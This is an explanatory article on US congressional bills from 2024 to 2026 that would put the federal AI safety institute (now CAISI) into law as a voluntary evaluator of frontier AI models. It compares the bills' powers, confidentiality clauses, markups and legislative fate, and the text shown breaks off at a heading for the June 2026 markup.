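# US bills to put the federal AI safety institute (now CAISI) into law as an evaluator of frontier models

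## The AI Safety Institute and its lack of statutory authority

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small federal office that tested advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The office still exists only by executive decision, because Congress has never passed a law establishing it under either name. Since 2024, members of both parties have proposed to codify it, or establish it in statute. Others have drafted bills that would give the testing to a different office.

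The bills concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They define these models differently, for example by the amount of computation used in training or by the developer's revenue. They differ more sharply over what the government could do once a model meets the definition. Before these bills, the institute could do only what developers allowed.

### Origins, staff and money

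President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. An executive order can direct federal agencies to use powers that Congress has already granted, but it cannot create new ones. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, begin work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, and set out procedures for red-teaming, which means testing a model by attacking it as an adversary would. These provisions do not mention a safety institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced one later that week, in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), to carry out its new duties.

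Placing the institute in NIST did much to shape its character, because NIST publishes voluntary standards and does not regulate companies. NIST is also large compared with the institute, with about 3,400 staff and an annual budget of just over $1.6 billion, according to VentureBeat's *Biden appoints AI Safety Institute leaders as NIST funding concerns linger*. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser who had worked on the executive order, became the institute's first director. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview transcript from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kelly described the institute's work as testing, guidance and research, and said that it was "not a regulatory organization." That July the institute had published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices, all of them voluntary.

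The institute's staff stayed small. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), the political philosopher Rob Reich recalled being roughly the fifth person to join, in April 2024. Stanford University lent him to the government and kept paying his salary, which he counted among his main qualifications for the post. He also said that Congress had never authorized or funded the institute, which relied on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget.

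Reich was right about authorization but not quite right about funding. An authorization law permits a program and sets a spending ceiling, while a separate appropriations law provides the money. The institute did get an appropriation of up to $10 million in the spending bill for fiscal year 2024, Senate Democrats reported in *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-of-its-Kind Funding to Establish a US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Its parent agency's overall budget fell by more than 10 percent that year, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Kelly's interviewer at CSIS put the budget of the institute's British counterpart at 50 million pounds a year, or about $65 million.

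### What "voluntary" meant

In the summer of 2023, before the institute existed, the White House negotiated commitments from leading AI companies to let outsiders test their newest models before release. The institute put that general promise into practice through separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST announced on August 29, 2024, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation*. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release and work with it on research into how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to suggest ways for the companies to make their models safer.

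These memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Neither side published the full text, and Tech Policy Press pointed out in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that the announcement mentioned no consequence for a company that disregarded the results. If OpenAI or Anthropic had withheld a model, the institute could not have demanded it, fined the company or delayed the release. Developers that had not signed had no obligations to it. The Congressional Research Service later observed in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for the public to learn about the testing.

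The companies cooperated, and as far as Reich knew, none had withdrawn from the voluntary framework by the time Reich left in January 2025. Reich thought they were acting out of self-interest. A developer that admits government testers can say that it doesn't rely only on its own evaluations, and it may be better protected from liability if something goes wrong. This is probably the best argument for the voluntary approach, but it holds only as long as a developer gains more from being tested than it loses. The argument is weaker when a test result might delay a valuable product.

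The December 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model shows how the arrangement worked. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) had access to a version of the model for a limited period before its release. They ran separate tests of its abilities in biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from public competitions, the American team found that o1 solved 45 percent of the tasks within ten attempts each, compared with 35 percent for the best older model in the comparison. The two institutes gave OpenAI their first findings before the release, but the decision to release the model was OpenAI's. They warned against taking the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit to release, and wrote that more time and resources would have allowed clearer conclusions.

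In October 2024, a White House national security memorandum raised the institute's standing. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024), it made the Commerce Department the government's main point of contact with AI developers and gave the institute 180 days to pursue "voluntary preliminary testing" of at least two frontier models. The memorandum imposed no duty on the developers.

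### The compulsory reporting rule

Developers did face one binding requirement in this period, but it belonged to a different office and rested on the Defense Production Act. This Cold War law lets the president direct private industry in support of national defense. It also lets the president obtain information from companies, by subpoena if necessary, to study the country's industrial base. Biden used it in the 2023 order to give the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from the developers of the most powerful models.

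The duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the model learned mainly from biological sequence data. Developers of these models had to report their training plans, their measures against theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the results of their red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. Few companies came near these thresholds at first. Kelly told the CSIS audience in July 2024 that most models on the market had used about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold.

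The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, administered the scheme and sent developers a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. That September, the *Federal Register* published the bureau's proposal for regular reporting, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Each quarter, developers would notify the bureau of any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, then have 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. The U.S. Department of Commerce wrote in *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) that developers had complied with the order by reporting their safety test results, training plans and large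 clusters.

The requirement covered only information. A developer had to report the results of its red-team tests, but it did not have to let the government test the model, and the bureau could not block a release because of what the developer reported.

Even this much drew objections in Congress. In June 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that Congress had meant the Defense Production Act for securing supplies in wartime (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA*, 2024). At a House hearing, another lawmaker complained that Congress had never authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. The bureau argued in its proposed rule that the armed forces and their suppliers increasingly depend on these models, so the government needs to know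 whether the models are reliable and secure. The Act's broad wording on industry studies favors the bureau. The critics' stronger argument was that Congress did not have AI safety in mind when it wrote that wording.

President Trump ended the argument on January 20, 2025, by rescinding Executive Order 14110, which the bureau had drafted its quarterly rule to carry out.

### Safety frameworks and the three powers

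Test results are only part of what a government might want from a developer. Several companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do at given levels of danger. Some of these commitments are specific enough for an outsider to check. For example, OpenAI (2024) rated the risks of its models as low, medium, high or critical, and stated that it could deploy only those that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. If OpenAI had released a model it had scored "high", anyone could have pointed to the breach. Outsiders would have found it much harder to tell whether a "medium" was deserved, because OpenAI ran the tests and awarded the score.

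An agency could deal with a commitment like this in several ways, each requiring a different legal power. The bills from 2024 onward grant different combinations of these powers.

The power to require testing is the legal authority to make a developer submit a model for evaluation, or to evaluate it without the developer's consent. An agency with this power could run its own tests and check whether the results support a "medium" rating.

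The power to review safety plans is legal authority to obtain a developer's safety framework and assess its quality. The agency might find that the company's threshold for a "high" rating is too high, or that its tests would miss the danger they are meant to detect, even if the company has kept every promise it made.

The power to judge compliance is the legal authority to decide whether a developer has met a rule or followed its own plan, with consequences if it has not, such as a fine or an order to keep the model off the market. An agency that can test models and read plans but lacks this power can only report what it finds.

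The AI Safety Institute had none of these three powers. It tested models by invitation and could advise developers on what a good safety plan contains. The Bureau of Industry and Security came closest to having the power to review safety plans, since developers had to tell it what steps they had taken to meet their safety objectives. But it had no mandate to approve or reject those steps.

### Life without a statute

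The Commerce Department created the institute as an office inside one of its existing agencies. No act of Congress fixed the institute's name, listed its duties or required the department to keep it open, so a later secretary could rename it, give it other work or close it. The 2024 appropriation paid for setting the institute up but did not oblige anyone to maintain it afterward. Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in 2025 without needing a vote in Congress, and a year later FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that it still lacked formal authorization.

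This insecurity is the main argument for codifying the institute, and people with quite different views of AI regulation have made that argument. More than 45 companies and advocacy groups asked for "appropriate authorization" in a 2024 letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. Obernolte, who had objected to the reporting rule, later told a House hearing that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to start its own agency, as the government technology outlet MeriTalk reported.

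Putting the institute into law would require the executive branch to keep it until Congress changed the law. It would not guarantee funding, since Congress can authorize a program and then appropriate nothing for it. It would also give the institute no power over developers unless the text of the law did so. Under a purely voluntary mandate, the institute would still need the consent of developers such as OpenAI to test their unreleased models.

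### How a bill moves through Congress

A bill begins when a member of the House or Senate introduces it, though some sponsors first release the text for comment as a discussion draft. The bill then goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's leaders choose which bills get a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to advance it, and most bills never get one.

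A bill that clears committee goes onto the chamber's calendar, the list of measures ready for debate. The chamber's leaders decide which of these bills get a vote, so a bill can wait for months or never get one. The House and the Senate must pass identical text before the president can sign it.

All of this has to happen within a single two-year Congress. The 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and the 119th runs until January 3, 2027. A bill expires if it has not become law by the end of the Congress in which it was introduced. A sponsor who wants to try again must reintroduce it under a new number and take it back through committee.

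## The Future of AI Innovation Act, 2024 and 2026

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) on April 18, 2024, when the AI Safety Institute was about five months old. Her main partner was Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined them. Most of the bill deals with AI research, including federal datasets, prize competitions and testbeds (facilities for trying out AI systems under controlled conditions). Section 101 would have written the institute into law.

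The bill exists in three versions. The Commerce Committee replaced the original text before sending the bill to the full Senate. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), the official print from December 2024, contains both versions, with the original marked as deleted. Young and Cantwell reintroduced the bill as S. 3952 on February 26, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) contains this third version.

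### The institute in three texts

| | Introduced, April 2024 | Reported, December 2024 | Reintroduced, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Deadline for setting it up | One year | 90 days | 90 days |
| Mission | Help develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI; help agencies adopt AI; write guidelines that promote standards and innovation | Help develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI | Same as 2024 reported text |
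| Main evaluation function | "conducting evaluations to assess the impacts" of AI systems | "assessing" AI systems | "assessing" AI systems |
| Kind of AI development its guidance should promote | "safe" | "reliable and secure" | "secure" |
| Confidentiality of company material | No clause | Protected from public-records requests | Protected from public-records requests |
| New enforcement authority | None | None | None |

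Most of the cuts were made in 2024. The original bill would have required the institute to study "system and model safety" and run regular capability evaluations, with red-teaming where its director saw fit. The institute would also have examined how foundation models (defined in the bill as models trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks) behave after others retrain them, and written guidelines for tracking incidents in which AI causes harm. The reported version drops these duties but keeps a weaker one, "supporting" red-teaming, along with the job of cataloging and testing the metrics that companies and academics already use. In that version's section on the institute, the word "safety" appears only in the names of the institute and its advisory consortium. The 2026 version uses the Trump administration's new name for the office, so the word no longer appears in that section.

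Cantwell and Young made these cuts in the replacement text they drafted for the committee, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican and the bill's main opponent, did not win them in a vote, but he may have influenced them, since Axios reported before the meeting that he and Cantwell were negotiating changes to the bills on the agenda.

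The sponsors' publicity continued to describe work that had been cut from the bill. On the day of the committee vote, the Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, said the institute would develop "rigorous testing for advanced AI models," but by then the bill called only for metrics and methods of testing. The Office of Senator Todd Young's announcement of the 2026 bill, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), promised "clear transparency documentation standards." The original 2024 bill gave the institute a similar task, but the 2026 bill does not list it among the institute's functions.

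The institute could probably have gone on testing models anyway. The original bill gave a closed list of functions, while the later versions only list what the functions "include." Under any of the three texts, NIST could have argued that work like the 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model fell within the institute's mission. But the reported text gives the testing less protection than the office itself. Under that text, a NIST director could legally have stopped evaluating frontier models and assigned the staff to work on watermarks and cybersecurity guidance instead.

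The later texts also say less about how the institute would run. The original bill gave it its own director, who could hire staff and accept gifts. The reported version assigns nearly all the duties to the director of NIST. None of the three versions sets a spending ceiling for the institute in the section that creates it, so Congress could have put the institute into law and left it as small as before.

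The 2026 version lengthens the list of functions from seven to seventeen. Some of the additions are relevant to severe risks, such as examining safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and helping federal agencies run their own evaluations. Others have little to do with frontier models. The center would draw up a list of high-priority occupations for AI training, study weaknesses in the hardware supply chain, and look for ways the government could use AI against fraud. With a few dozen people and no guaranteed budget, the center could easily spend its time on these tasks instead of on severe risks.

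### What the institute could ask of a developer

Four provisions determine how much power the institute would have over a company such as OpenAI.

The list of functions lets the institute assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information." It could read a developer's published safety framework and presumably test a model already on the market. It could also accept early access to an unreleased model, as it did with o1. If the developer refused, the institute could not require access to the model or to the developer's internal test results.

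Section 102(i) would create a test program for foundation models. Under the original bill, the institute's director would have run it in coordination with the Department of Energy. That version listed seven tasks, including identifying scenarios in which models could pose risks and, where officials thought it appropriate, publishing the findings for a general audience. The substitute cut all seven, leaving a duty to give companies "the opportunity to voluntarily test" their models. It also put the head of NIST and the Secretary of Energy jointly in charge and opened the program to companies that build AI agents and robots on top of foundation models. The program would end after seven years, along with the wider testbed program it belongs to.

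That wider program focuses more on national security. Officials would give priority to finding security vulnerabilities in AI systems, including those related to autonomous hacking and to chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and could use classified facilities at the national laboratories if necessary. This could have given the government much better testing equipment than the institute had, but participation would still have been voluntary for companies.

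The confidentiality provisions first appeared in the 2024 substitute. They exempt material from public records requests under the Freedom of Information Act if a company gives it to the institute and deems it confidential. Only the company and the institute may see this material, although NIST's director may release aggregated information with identifying details removed. A developer sharing an unreleased model has good reason to want this protection, because a leak could help its competitors.

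The drawback is that the company alone decides what is confidential, and the bill gives the institute no way to challenge that decision. Read literally, the clause would also stop the institute from sharing confidential material with another agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, even if the material pointed to a serious danger. It is unclear whether the institute's own test results would count as the company's confidential content. If they did, the institute might be unable to warn the rest of the government about a specific model.

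The last provision is a rule of construction, a clause that limits how courts and agencies may interpret a law. Under this one, the bill would give NIST's director no new enforcement authority. NIST had no such authority over AI developers, so it would still have none. A similar clause in section 102 prevents that section from being read to require anyone to disclose information.

The bill therefore grants none of the three powers. The institute could not require testing, obtain unpublished safety plans, or judge compliance. It could comment on plans that developers had published or write best practices for such plans. All of its standards would be voluntary, so developers would have little to comply with. The bill has no threshold based on training compute or revenue because it imposes no duties on developers.

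### The July 2024 markup

Cantwell's committee took up the bill on July 31, 2024, at a markup with 33 bills on the agenda. Two days earlier, the companies and advocacy groups behind the 2024 letter had urged Congress to pass it. The bill's supporters included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, according to the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Cantwell was pleased with the range of supporters and told the committee that it was hard to get Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, and Palantir, a defense software company, to sign the same letter.

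In a recording of the meeting posted by Forbes, Cantwell presented the bill as a measure for American competitiveness and stressed that it contained no new requirements for companies. She said that the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and other countries had set up similar institutes, and that the United States should lead on reliability and transparency.

Cruz saw the bill as a step toward European-style regulation. In an opening statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he accused large AI companies of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to their own advantage. He argued that the companies exaggerated the dangers of their products, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauded the resulting bureaucracy. He called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical" and warned that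 smaller competitors would suffer and China would catch up.

The industry letter gave this argument some support, since companies rarely campaign for an agency that could cause them trouble, and this one could not. But regulatory capture usually works by imposing costs that only large companies can bear, and the bill imposed none. Cruz's better point was that voluntary guidance can become mandatory. Another regulator can copy a NIST standard into a binding rule, or a large customer can require its suppliers to follow it. He predicted that agencies would make NIST's risk management framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems, binding in this way, and that every AI product would then need an environmental review. Nothing in the bill required or authorized such a review.

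### Cruz's amendments

Cruz had filed dozens of amendments before the markup. According to Axios, one of them would have replaced the bill with a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's executive order and in the White House's "AI Bill of Rights," a 2022 statement of principles. It would also have required Congress to approve any major AI rule from the Commerce Department. Cruz did not ask for a vote on it at the markup.

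He did ask for votes on three others, and the committee rejected each one. The first, which would have barred agencies from imposing environmental assessments on AI development, failed 14 to 12. The second, which would have rescinded Biden's executive order, failed by the same margin. Cruz said during the debate that a new President Trump would rescind the order on his first day in office, and Trump did rescind it in January 2025.

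The third amendment would have required both the House and the Senate to approve any agreement with a foreign government about overseeing or regulating private-sector AI before it took effect. Cantwell objected that even a modest agreement with Japan on research facilities would have to go through Congress. The amendment might also have affected the institute's cooperation with its British counterpart, which rested on a nonbinding agreement. Young joined the Democrats in opposing it, and it failed 15 to 11.

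Cruz won two amendments on this bill and lost three. The recording shows that Senator Amy Klobuchar's motion to approve the bill incorporated his amendments 4 and 5, together with amendments from Senators Ted Budd, Brian Schatz and Young. Press reports differed on how many of Cruz's amendments had passed. Transformer wrote that several had, while MeriTalk wrote that at least one had. The committee's list of the day's actions, Senate Commerce Committee (2024), confirms that the bill passed by voice vote.

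Comparing the substitute with the text the committee later reported reveals at least part of what the two contained. The most striking addition is section 304, which both Transformer and MeriTalk attributed to Cruz. Within seven days of the bill becoming law, the president would have to forbid federal agencies from promoting any of 13 listed ideas about AI, race and sex. The list includes the idea that one race or sex is inherently superior to another, and the idea that AI developers should test their systems for disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for one group than for another.

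This would have barred the institute from recommending disparate-impact testing, even in voluntary guidance, although the original bill had listed bias among the things the foundation model program should measure. The bill gave the institute only advisory powers, and Cantwell and Young accepted this limit on them.

Section 305 is probably the other Cruz amendment, since it closely matches his complaint about companies placing their people in government. It applies to "temporary fellows," meaning contractors, consultants and others who work for an agency without being federal employees. Each fellow and the head of the agency would have to certify that the fellow would not perform inherently governmental functions, and inspectors general would check each year who was paying the fellows. The section may well have covered people like Rob Reich, who worked at the institute while Stanford paid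 his salary. Because the institute had little money of its own, it had good reason to use such arrangements, and the extra paperwork would have mattered more to it than to a larger agency.

The committee also added a provision that bars organizations under the control or influence of certain foreign governments from using the institute's resources, and another that creates a nonprofit foundation to raise money for NIST's work.

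The committee then approved the amended bill by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted.

Two other bills approved that morning would have added more outside checks on AI systems. The VET AI Act, from Hickenlooper and the Republican Shelley Moore Capito, directed NIST to write specifications for third-party evaluators, who would verify how companies develop and test their systems instead of NIST doing so itself. The AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, from the Republican John Thune and Klobuchar, went further. Transformer reported that it would have had NIST recommend safeguards for "high-impact" AI systems and required companies deploying "critical-impact" systems to carry out detailed risk assessments. Thune told the committee that deployers of high-impact systems would have to report to the Commerce Department on how they managed risk, but would not have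 to hand over data. Cruz pointed out that it was the only AI bill on the agenda with mandatory standards and enforcement by the Justice Department. The committee rejected his amendment to limit enforcement to critical infrastructure, then approved the bill, both by voice vote. The bill came closer than Cantwell's to creating a power to review safety plans, but it covered how organizations such as banks, employers and hospitals use AI, not the safety frameworks of frontier developers.

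### Should access to models be voluntary?

The sponsors defended a voluntary institute mainly on grounds of innovation and trade. Cantwell told the committee that technical standards affect about 93 percent of global trade, and credited American leadership on the internet to standards that government and industry had developed together. If American experts write the first good tests for AI, other countries may adopt them, and American companies would then not have to adapt their products to tests written elsewhere. Young argued that voluntary standards would leave room for innovation "while accounting for potential risks."

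A more practical argument for a voluntary institute is that it could improve the tests before any law required developers to pass them. In 2024, evaluators were still working out how to measure dangerous capabilities, and the testers of o1 warned against treating their results as proof of safety. Making such tests mandatory might have given false assurance or blocked harmless models. Companies might also be more candid with scientists who cannot fine them than with a regulator that can. This view gained some support when OpenAI and Anthropic signed access agreements with the institute less than a month after the markup.

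In policy recommendations from April 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, instead asked governments to require third-party audits of powerful AI systems. The basic objection to a voluntary system is that the developers most in need of testing can decline it. A company that suspects its new model is dangerous, or is rushing to beat a competitor, has the most to lose from government testing.

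The bill does little to answer this objection. It does not require the institute to publish a list of the developers that refused access, which would have put some public pressure on them. A developer that took part could keep embarrassing material out of public view by deeming it confidential. The institute would also have a reason to soften its findings about a company, because it would need that company's permission for further tests.

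Much of the disagreement is about what a voluntary institute would lead to. Cruz opposed the bill because he expected it to be the first step toward binding regulation. People who want binding regulation have reason to worry that Congress would pass the bill, claim to have dealt with frontier AI, and go no further. The text is compatible with either outcome. It would have kept a group of government experts in place, and a later Congress could have given them real powers, but it contained no deadline or trigger that would have made Congress consider doing so.

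### From the calendar to a new Congress

Cantwell formally reported the bill to the Senate on December 18, 2024, four and a half months after the markup. It went onto the calendar as No. 725, with 16 days left in the 118th Congress. By then nine senators had put their names to it, including the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, who could have scheduled a vote, but the Senate never held one. The bill and a House counterpart expired with that Congress.

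Republicans won control of the Senate in the 2024 election, and Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee, with Cantwell as its senior Democrat (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Since then, Cruz's main interest in AI policy has been limiting state regulation. In 2025 he tried to block state AI laws through a budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. He renewed the effort that September with his own framework for AI policy (Roll Call, *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, 2025).

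Young and Cantwell adapted their bill to these conditions. Young's name now came first, and his office said the new version reflected President Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute. They kept the section on temporary fellows, which probably came from Cruz, but dropped the foundation for NIST and section 304, the list of forbidden ideas. Cruz may have had less reason to want the list by then, because Trump had issued his own executive order on political bias in AI. The wording of the clauses on voluntary information, confidentiality and enforcement hardly changed.

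The 2026 bill has not become law. Cruz, as chairman, largely decides which bills the committee takes up, and the bill will expire if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in January. Parts of its text may survive in other legislation. *The Great American AI Act*, a House discussion draft from June 2026, has sections on testbeds, grand challenges and temporary fellows, with titles the same or nearly the same as the bill's.

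## The House bills to authorize the center, 2024 and 2026

On September 9, 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, who had objected to the compulsory reporting rule, introduced H.R. 9497, his own bill to put a testing center into law. His main partner was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who led the House's AI task force with him. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma and Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Science Committee, also sponsored it. Unlike the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, the bill dealt almost entirely with the center.

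### The 2024 bill

The *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* would have required the head of NIST to establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability and either run it or appoint someone to run it. The bill set no deadline, and the requirement applied only if Congress provided the money.

Under H.R. 9497, the center's activities "may include" evaluating what AI systems can do, researching how to measure their reliability and safety, and advising other agencies. The bill defines red-teaming at some length but mentions it only as one of the testing methods the center could research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table*, which compares the bill with the Senate's, found the House version's mission broader and more focused on safety. It also criticized both bills for describing testing too indirectly, and argued that the new body should be able to red-team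 models itself. The House bill would not have stopped the center from red-teaming a model that a developer had lent it. But the two main tasks it required were supporting research on AI risks and assessing scenarios in which AI could threaten economic or national security, and the center could have done both without testing a frontier model.

Under a rule of construction, the bill would have given NIST no new enforcement authority, given no agency new regulatory authority, and required no company to share data. The section would have expired after six years.

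The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the bill's endorsers, along with advocacy groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### The bar on regulatory use

The clause headed "Limitation" has the largest consequences for safety frameworks. If a company gives NIST information for the center's work, no federal, state, local or tribal agency may use that information "to regulate the activity of such entity."

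Suppose a developer gives the center its unpublished safety framework and internal test results, and the center's scientists find that the company has released a model that exceeds the company's own danger threshold. The scientists could tell the company. They could probably also tell the Department of Homeland Security, because H.R. 9497 lacked the Senate bill's rule that only the company and the institute may see confidential material. Homeland Security could then prepare defenses against misuse of the model, and the Pentagon could decide not to buy it, since neither step regulates the developer. But no agency could use the documents to fine the company or order the model off the market, and a state that required developers to follow their own frameworks could not use them as evidence.

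The center might therefore learn more than anyone else in government about whether developers keep their promises, but no regulator could act on what the center learned from them. If a later Congress wanted the center to check safety frameworks for a regulator, it would first have to repeal or amend the bar.

The bar probably does not protect a framework that a company has already published, because a regulator can read it without the center's help. Another clause left existing duties to report information to the government unchanged, so an agency with its own legal power to demand documents could still use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security was using such a power in September 2024. It is less clear whether the center's own test results count as information "provided to" NIST. The center would produce them, but only because the company had provided the model. A cautious agency would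 probably assume the bar applied.

The case for the clause is that it would encourage candor, and that without it the government may see nothing, because the system is voluntary. However, OpenAI and Anthropic signed their access agreements less than two weeks before Obernolte introduced the bill, when no statute offered them this protection. The companies evidently did not need a new law to begin cooperating, although the unpublished text of their agreements may contain a similar promise.

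### The first markup and the end of the bill

The Science Committee took up the bill two days after its introduction. *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) contains a transcript of the meeting. Obernolte told his colleagues that the center's standards would be voluntary and based on consensus. Lofgren supported the bill but thought it "significantly underfunds" the center. She also saw no need to drop the AI Safety Institute's name, saying the change could cause confusion at home and abroad.

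The committee adopted two small amendments by voice vote. Sean Casten of Illinois added labor organizations to the groups the center would work with, and Haley Stevens of Michigan added privacy and confidentiality to its areas of research.

Stevens also offered an amendment on the bill's $10 million authorization for fiscal year 2025. Judging from Lucas's reply, it would have removed the figure. Stevens pointed out that Britain had put more than $100 million into its institute and that Canada had pledged $50 million. Lucas answered that $10 million matched the institute's 2024 appropriation and was "more than enough" for now, and that authorizing the center without a figure would be a blank check. He described the sum as $10 million per year, but the bill authorized it for only one year. Stevens withdrew the amendment, and the committee approved the bill by voice vote.

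The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) still listed the bill as "ordered reported" on December 18, meaning that the committee had voted for it but had not yet filed the report that would put it on the House calendar. The bill expired when the 118th Congress ended 16 days later.

### Lieu's version, April 2026

Lieu revived the text in April 2026 as section 101 of H.R. 8516, the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a long bill that also covers deepfakes, whistleblowers and AI education. The bill uses the Trump administration's name for the center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the center's mission still includes the safety of AI systems. The optional activities, the six-year sunset, the bar on regulatory use and the ban on requiring companies to share data are nearly word for word the same as in 2024. The bill again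 authorizes $10 million for a single year, now fiscal 2027.

### Obernolte's version, June 2026

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on June 18, 2026, with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three Republicans, including Brian Babin of Texas, the new chairman of the Science Committee. A week later, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) replaced the original text.

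The substitute changes the office's name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the initials CAISI. The bill's amendment to the table of contents mistakenly still has "Standards" in the name. The substitute never uses the word "safety" and focuses on risk to national and economic security.

In one respect the bill is stronger than its predecessor. The 2024 text listed things the center might do, while this one lists things its director "shall" do. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to establish the center inside NIST and three months to appoint a director. The director would then have to:

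- evaluate advanced AI systems developed in the United States and in foreign adversaries such as China, and compare the two countries' progress;
- set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers, under which the center could run classified or unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks;
- examine and help improve defenses against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), tampering, theft of models and similar attacks;
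- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and assess whether developers are adopting them.

The director would have 180 days to define which systems count as "covered," based on characteristics and capabilities that matter for national or economic security. The bill sets no threshold for training compute or revenue, so the center could adjust the definition as models change. Developers would have little reason to contest the definition, because coverage would impose no obligations on them.

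The director would thus have a duty to evaluate American frontier models but no right to obtain them. If a developer declined an agreement, the center would have to wait for the model's release. The substitute denies the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority."

The duty to assess whether developers are adopting voluntary standards is the closest either of Obernolte's bills comes to reviewing safety plans. If NIST published good practices for safety frameworks, the director would have to assess whether OpenAI, for example, was following them. OpenAI could refuse to show the director anything it had not published, and an unfavorable assessment would carry no penalty.

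### Confidentiality in the new bill

The substitute again includes the bar on regulatory use. It would also exempt material that a developer gives the center from public-records requests, and the center could publish that material only with the developer's consent. The director could publish evaluations of American and foreign systems, but the clause that allows this does not mention tests carried out under a voluntary agreement, which are the tests most likely to involve an unreleased model.

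The center could still warn the rest of the government about risks. Its stated activities include helping companies and federal agencies exchange information about them, and its director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The White House might quickly learn that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, but no agency could rely on the developer's information to regulate that developer's conduct.

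The committee's official record says the substitute made "conforming and technical changes," but one change may have had a larger effect. The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in the draft prepared for introduction, stated that the bill would not modify any existing requirement to report information to an agency. The substitute omits this clause. A developer could therefore argue that once it has given the center a document, a regulator may not use that document, even if the regulator obtained it separately. A court might well reject this argument, since Congress is unlikely to have meant to let companies shield documents by sending NIST a copy. But the 2024 bill would have made the argument much harder to defend.

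The bill also allows, but does not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether the center should move elsewhere in the department or become its own agency, and to recommend additional powers for it. The rest of the section would expire five years after becoming law, ending the center's legal basis unless Congress renewed it.

### The June 2026 markup

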